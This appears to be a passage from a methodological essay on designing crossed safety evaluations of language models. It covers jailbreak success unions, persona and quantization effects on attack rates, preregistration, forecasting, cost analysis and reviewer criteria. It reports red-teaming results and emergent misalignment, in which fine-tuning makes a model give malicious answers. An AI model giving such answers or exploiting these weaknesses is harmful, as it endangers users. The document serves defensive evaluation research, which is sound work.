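Three versions of one attack were tested on a Mistral model with 100 harmful requests. In the shortest setting, the versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests, and 48% of the requests got through with at least one version. A defender who looked only at the best version would miss half of the vulnerable requests. For a second attack with 36 settings, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests to a Llama model, and 43% got through with at least one setting.

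The 48% union is not enough to support Maple and colleagues' conclusion that different versions succeed on different requests. If each version succeeded on an unrelated random set of requests, the expected union would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%. Running the best version three times could give an even larger union, up to 56% if its successes were random each time. The missing control is to do this and measure how far the union grows beyond the 24% from a single run. If it stays near 24%, the versions do expose different weaknesses.

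Union coverage never falls when a tester adds a condition, because a prompt that has failed once stays in the count. If each condition independently made 1% of prompts fail, 36 conditions would give a union of 30% and 180 would give 84%. A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way, so a union of 84% may result from a dangerous model, a very long test or a poor judge. Two models' unions are comparable only if testers used the same conditions and the same number of attempts for both. The most useful report plots the union against the number of conditions tried.

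The union is most relevant to an attacker who can try every condition until one works. An ordinary user meets only a few conditions, so the failure rate in each cell, weighted by how often people use that combination, measures their risk better.

### Acting on a failure nobody can explain

An unexplained failure justifies action when it recurs on new requests, people confirm that the answers are harmful, and someone is likely to encounter the combination or seek it out. The more serious the harm and the easier the remedy, the less certainty a company needs before acting. Confirmation matters most for a cell that stood out among dozens of comparisons, because the most extreme result in a large grid is often partly due to chance.

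Suppose a company were about to release Llama-2 7B with the conscientious persona. Attacks succeeded on 54% of 520 requests with that persona, which is enough reason to delay the release even without an explanation of the model's activations. The lack of a rule does affect the choice of remedy. Replacing the persona would be easy, but all 15 role prompts that Park and colleagues tried also made the model more vulnerable to LAA, so the company would have to test the replacement. A separate filter on the model's answers might be safer because it wouldn't have to depend on the persona, but it would also need testing against the same attack.

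In Llama-3 8B, the conscientious persona reduced LAA's success from 88% to 76%, so the same evidence doesn't justify a general ban on conscientious personas. The company should record the failing combination and test it again whenever the model, the system prompt or the compression changes. Because the cause is unknown, retesting is the only way to tell whether an update has removed the failure or brought it back.

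## Deciding whether to run or accept a crossed study

A team can settle most of the questions raised so far before it runs any models. It needs a one-page record of the study's purpose, what each explanation predicts and what the team would do after each result. If the team can't fill in the page, or if it would do the same thing whatever the result, it should spend the money on something else.

### The record

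The example below uses the invented rates from earlier: 5% harmful answers at baseline, 15% in the second language and 10% after 4-bit quantization. The team suspects the English sample text that many quantizers use.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Explanation: does English sample text make quantization more harmful in the second language? |
| Null prediction | 20% in the combined cell if the effects add, 27% if they add in log-odds |
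| Rival prediction | 35% with English sample text, 20–27% with second-language sample text, and a smaller excess at 8 bits |
| Measurement checks | Harmless controls in every cell, a count of garbled answers, and native readers for requests where the verdict changes |
| Smallest interaction that matters | 8 points, the distance from the top of the null range to the rival prediction |
| What each result would change | Described below |

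The rival prediction is that harm will increase, not decrease, and that the increase will be smaller at 8 bits. It also includes a change the team can make that should eliminate the effect. With the 8-point minimum, the study needs roughly 400 shared prompts per cell if outcomes in different cells have a correlation of 0.5.

If the combined rate is near 35% and falls when the team changes the sample text, developers have a reason to calibrate in the languages they serve. If it stays near 35% after the change, the sample text is not the cause. The team would end the project if the combined rate were between 20% and 27%. A rate below 15% would be a crossover, and the team would first check whether the judge had marked garbled answers as harmless.

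A team that has no mechanism to test can still propose coverage testing, but it then has to record who will use the combination and what failure rate would lead someone to act.

The record also has to fix the details that researchers could otherwise adjust after seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioral experiments on language models. Researchers commit in advance to the exact model version, the quantization scheme, the full prompts, the judge's version and instructions, and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during piloting. A researcher who tried fifteen wordings may have done nothing wrong, but may have kept the one that gave the expected pattern.

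To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated a test of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro argues that ordinary benchmarks allow less of this variation because their test sets and metrics are fixed. A crossed evaluation falls in between, because it often uses a standard set of harmful requests but the researcher still chooses the languages, quantizer, attacks and judge.

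### Measuring surprise in advance

Once a result is known, people tend to feel that they expected it. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, recommend collecting forecasts before an experiment, so that researchers can compare the result with what people expected as well as with "no effect". A null result can then be informative if it contradicts the average forecast.

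For a crossed study, the team can show forecasters the baseline and the two single-factor rates and ask only for the combined rate. That way, mistakes about the other three cells don't enter the forecast. It should also ask for the probability that the combined rate exceeds whatever threshold matters. One measure of surprise is

surprise = (observed rate − average forecast) / √(s² + SE²)

where s is the standard deviation of the individual forecasts and SE is the standard error of the observed rate. Suppose the forecasts average 24% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the team observes 38% on 300 prompts. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the surprise is 14/6.6, or about 2.1. The same 38% would be unremarkable if the forecasts had ranged from 10% to 60%.

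The survey can be small. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) collected 772 predictions from 106 people and concluded that 15 to 30 forecasters should be enough for similar projects. The only aspect of the format that mattered was the slider's range. Doubling it raised the average forecast from 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, so a team should use the same range throughout or let people type a number.

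Forecasters should preferably come from outside the team. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) surveyed twelve coauthors before running its experiments. Two of them put the chance that an AI agent would meet the highest bar of success at 10% or less, and one put it at 95%. The spread is useful, but coauthors have a stake in the result and have probably discussed it with each other.

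#### How accurate people are

Average forecasts are much more accurate than individual ones. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), 208 academic experts forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task, and the average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again quite predictive, although forecasters overestimated effects. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

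*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reports that, across five studies, 640 professionals did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. In a crossed study, the equivalent simple rules are the null models, additive or log-odds. If forecasters can't beat these on finished studies, we can learn little about a new result from their surprise at it.

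AI researchers may find their own field just as hard to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 experts 45 pairs of ideas from language research and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. A majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, which is about chance.

#### How accurate language models are

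Wen and colleagues also trained a GPT-4.1 model on 6,000 past comparisons and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs (64.4%), while the experts were right on 22. With so few pairs, the margin is uncertain. The model was also right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs and 63.6% of a small set of unpublished ideas.

In that study, a model's answer counted as correct only if it was right with the two ideas presented in either order. Independent guesses would be right both times only 25% of the time. Untrained models scored close to 50%, which the paper describes as random guessing, but they may have had some skill.

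Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning systems. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time and had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions shared about half their variance with the results. Its accuracy depended heavily on the task, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

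All five models underestimated large changes. When the actual change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. Even so, the forecasts need shrinking rather than enlarging, because anyone using a forecast needs the slope from prediction to result. For a straight-line fit, that is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so a predicted improvement of 10 points should count as about 8. This slope is below 1 for all five models. DellaVigna and Vivalt likewise recommend shrinking human forecasts and giving more weight to the forecasters with the best records.

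Past results help a model rank untried changes to AI systems more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual order, and 0.77 when it could read records of earlier experiments on the same system. Records from other systems also helped, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

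However, analogies can fail badly when the starting point differs. In one case, a simple method that averages the results of similar experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve a model by 0.018. The change worsened the model by 0.036 because it already used Muon. The language model, without any records, predicted that the change would worsen it by 0.035. A prompt printed in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) guards against this by requiring the forecaster to separate direct analogy from reasoning about mechanisms and to state the main uncertainty. The forecaster must also predict the median result of one fully specified run, and so can't hedge by describing what usually happens.

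Forecasts may be less useful when training is one of the factors. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether models could pick the best training runs partway through. On sets of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, their forecasts did no better than keeping the runs already ahead.

None of these studies tested forecasts of an interaction between robustness factors. Until one does, a team should report human and model forecasts separately and give little weight to either unless it has beaten the null models on earlier studies. The model's training data must end before those earlier studies appeared, because otherwise the model may reproduce published results instead of predicting them.

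### Is the answer worth the cost?

Suppose a company plans to release the 4-bit model in the second language. If more than 30% of harmful requests would succeed, releasing it would cost the company $200,000 in repairs and lost business, so it would rather run the full-precision model for an extra $40,000. After seeing the three separate rates, forecasters put the chance that more than 30% would succeed at 10%. These figures are invented.

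Without a study, the company would release the 4-bit model, because its expected loss of 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000 is less than the $40,000 cost of full precision. If it knew the combined rate, it would pay for full precision only in the 10% of cases that need it, at an expected cost of $4,000. Knowing the rate would therefore save an expected $16,000, which is the most any study could be worth to this decision.

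A 2×2 pilot with 100 prompts per cell and human checks costs $3,000. Suppose that, mostly because of judge and translation errors, it misses a dangerous rate 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The expected loss is then

- if the rate is dangerous: 0.1 × (0.9 × $40,000 + 0.1 × $200,000) = $5,600
- if it is acceptable: 0.9 × 0.05 × $40,000 = $1,800

| Option | Expected loss | Cost of study | Total |
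|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a study | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 2×2 pilot | $7,400 | $3,000 | $10,400 |
| 180-cell grid, assumed error-free | $4,000 | $60,000 | $64,000 |

The pilot saves $9,600 overall. The grid loses money even if its results contain no errors, because 179 of its cells are irrelevant to this release. If the company had five such releases to decide, perfect knowledge could be worth $80,000, but testing only those five combinations would cost much less than the grid.

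Whether the pilot is worth running depends more on the forecast probability of a dangerous rate than on the precision of the experiment. With these costs, the pilot is worth running if that probability is between about 3% and 65%. Below that range the company should release the 4-bit model without testing, and above it the company should go straight to full precision. The pilot is most valuable at 20%, where those two choices have equal expected costs.

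This decision strictly needs only the combined cell. Rerunning the other three is still sensible at this price, because it could expose a problem with the new prompts or the judge. For example, the company previously measured a rate of 15% in the second language at full precision, so a rate of 30% in the rerun would expose such a problem.

An explanatory study rarely has a dollar value, but the team can similarly calculate how much each result would change its beliefs. Suppose the team gives the sample-text explanation a 30% chance of being right, and a combined rate above 31% would occur 90% of the time if the explanation is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. Such a result would raise the probability to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.035) = 89%, and a lower rate would reduce it to 4%, so the team would learn a lot either way. If the explanation had predicted 25%, which is inside the null range, no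 result would have changed the probability much.

### Three studies judged by what was known beforehand

Applying the procedure to finished studies is a weak test, because knowing the results makes the right mechanism easier to find. The cases below use only facts that were public before each study, with notes where later knowledge affects the judgement.

A proposal to test unlearning under quantization would have passed these criteria. The rounding formula and the small size of unlearning updates were both public, so a proposer could have predicted that forgotten text would return at 4 bits, and that less of it would return at 8 bits. The obvious null prediction was the opposite, that quantization would lower the score. The main measure compares text with text, so it needs no judge, and a positive result would lead developers to test the quantized copy.

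In the earlier grid of 417 combinations, the unlearned knowledge had stayed hidden after quantization. A forecaster reasoning by analogy with that study would have expected no recovery, while one reasoning from the rounding step would have expected a lot. Such disagreement is a good reason to run an experiment. However, singling out the rounding step at all relies on hindsight. Zhang and colleagues left no dated prediction to show whether they thought of it before or after seeing the text return, and nobody can know how many other plausible mechanisms a proposer would have written down first.

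The case for running the system-prompt study to explain a mechanism was weaker. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that linked more extraverted models to greater vulnerability to jailbreaks, which gave a basis for predicting the direction of the effect. But their attacks were known to have been tuned against models with no persona, so a proposer could equally have predicted that any persona would make the attacks less effective. Neither prediction specified how the effect would change with the strength of the persona. The study was reasonable as coverage testing, because developers write system prompts for almost every product.

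Filling in the record would have improved the study's design. For the null prediction, the team would have had to work out how many model-attack pairs would show a rise by chance, and that number is close to the one it reported. For the smallest interaction, it would have had to work out what its sample could detect. With 50 requests per cell, rates near 20% and a correlation of 0.5, a single planned comparison can reliably detect a change of about 16 points, or about 25 after a Bonferroni correction for all 105 comparisons between a persona and no persona. The 56-point rise on Llama-2 7B exceeds both thresholds, but the team could not have known beforehand that such an effect existed. Without that knowledge, the sensible plan was to screen many system prompts that developers actually use and retest the worst ones on new requests.

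Benign multilingual fine-tuning is the hardest of the three to judge. If languages share the weights behind refusals, harmless training in one should affect the others about equally. The rival prediction was a larger change in the training language. Writing down both predictions would have shown that the study needed a third language, which it lacked. It would probably also have led to a smaller study, with one or two models, a few languages and native speakers to judge the answers, instead of 357 models and an automated judge.

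That smaller study might have missed the broad grid's most striking result, that model families moved in opposite directions. The earlier harmful fine-tuning had affected both tested models in much the same way, so a careful proposer following the procedure had little reason to include several families. With only a Qwen model, the team would have reported that harmless training generally made the model comply less.

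### Surprises that nobody forecast

Supporters of exploratory grids can generalize from that case and object that requiring a prediction will filter out discoveries nobody could predict. Their objection is supported by emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this effect. Owain Evans, one of its discoverers, told 80,000 Hours that the survey was small and that he knew of no theoretical argument that would have predicted the result.

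The example supports the objection less than it first appears to. The researchers found the effect by asking a wide range of questions after one kind of training, without crossing two known stressors, so the example is at least as much a reason to measure more outcomes as to fill in more cells. The survey also shows how forecasts can be useful, because asking people for predictions beforehand let the researchers show that the result was surprising without relying on anyone's memory.

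Still, some grids will contain effects that no mechanism suggested, and a team can look for them without testing every cell thoroughly. In a staged design, the team screens all the cells with a few prompts each, then retests only the most unusual. With 30 prompts in each of 180 cells, the screen takes 5,400 answers. At failure rates near 20%, each cell has a standard error of about 7 points, and the largest deviation produced by chance alone would be around 20 points. The screen will therefore flag some cells that deviate only by chance, but it will usually catch a cell that fails 50% of the time when the null model predicts 20%.

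The team then takes the five largest deviations and runs a 2×2 for each, with 300 new prompts per cell and human labels where the verdict changes. This adds 6,000 answers, for a total of 11,400, less than a third of the 36,000 that a grid with 200 prompts per cell would need. The retest avoids selection bias because the team did not use its prompts to choose the cells. The team should still correct for five tests and, if training is involved, use new seeds.

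A language model could help choose the follow-up experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 models design experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model matched the strongest human attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, and an attack success rate has those properties only if the judge is reliable.

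Retests don't help readers if teams publish only the ones that succeed. Vaccaro describes a large project in which psychologists repeated published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more nulls. Some journals go further and accept a study before its results exist. The *Journal of Development Economics* provisionally accepted the three field experiments in the survey by DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt this way, after assessing their rigor, feasibility and importance. If an AI conference did the same for crossed evaluations, results that matched the null prediction would be easier to publish.

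Staging leaves several gaps. A thin screen will miss most interactions of 10 or 15 points, some of which would matter to users. It covers only the listed factors and outcomes, so it would not have found emergent misalignment unless the list included questions unrelated to the training. Staging also can't stop a team from running the grid privately, choosing a result and then registering it as a prediction. With human participants such a search would be slow and expensive, but another run of a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, as Vaccaro points out. Disclosure of pilot work depends largely on honesty, though testing on new prompts chosen by someone outside the team would make a fake prediction harder to sustain.

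### A list for reviewers

A reviewer of a proposal can ask for the record. If a finished study has no record, the reviewer can reconstruct the null prediction from the single-factor cells, but should treat a mechanism first proposed after the results were known as a hypothesis.

Grounds for rejection, unless the team can supply what is missing:

- The study claims an interaction but lacks the baseline or one of the single-factor cells.
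- The claimed interaction could come from the judge, the translation or garbled answers, and nobody checked the combined cell.
- The team picked its main result from many comparisons and presents it as confirmed without a correction or a test on new prompts.
- For a proposal, no possible result would change an explanation or anyone's decision.

Grounds for a narrower claim:

- The interaction disappears on another reasonable scale. The paper should name the scale and claim synergy or antagonism only on that scale.
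- One model, one training seed or one language stands in for a whole class. The claim should cover only what the team tested.
- The interaction is not significant and its interval is wide. The paper should state the largest interaction that the data allow instead of reporting that there is none.
- The proposed mechanism fits the results but the team never tested it by changing the supposed cause.
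- The failure is real and repeatable but follows no known rule. The paper can warn people who use that combination, and should not predict what will happen in others.
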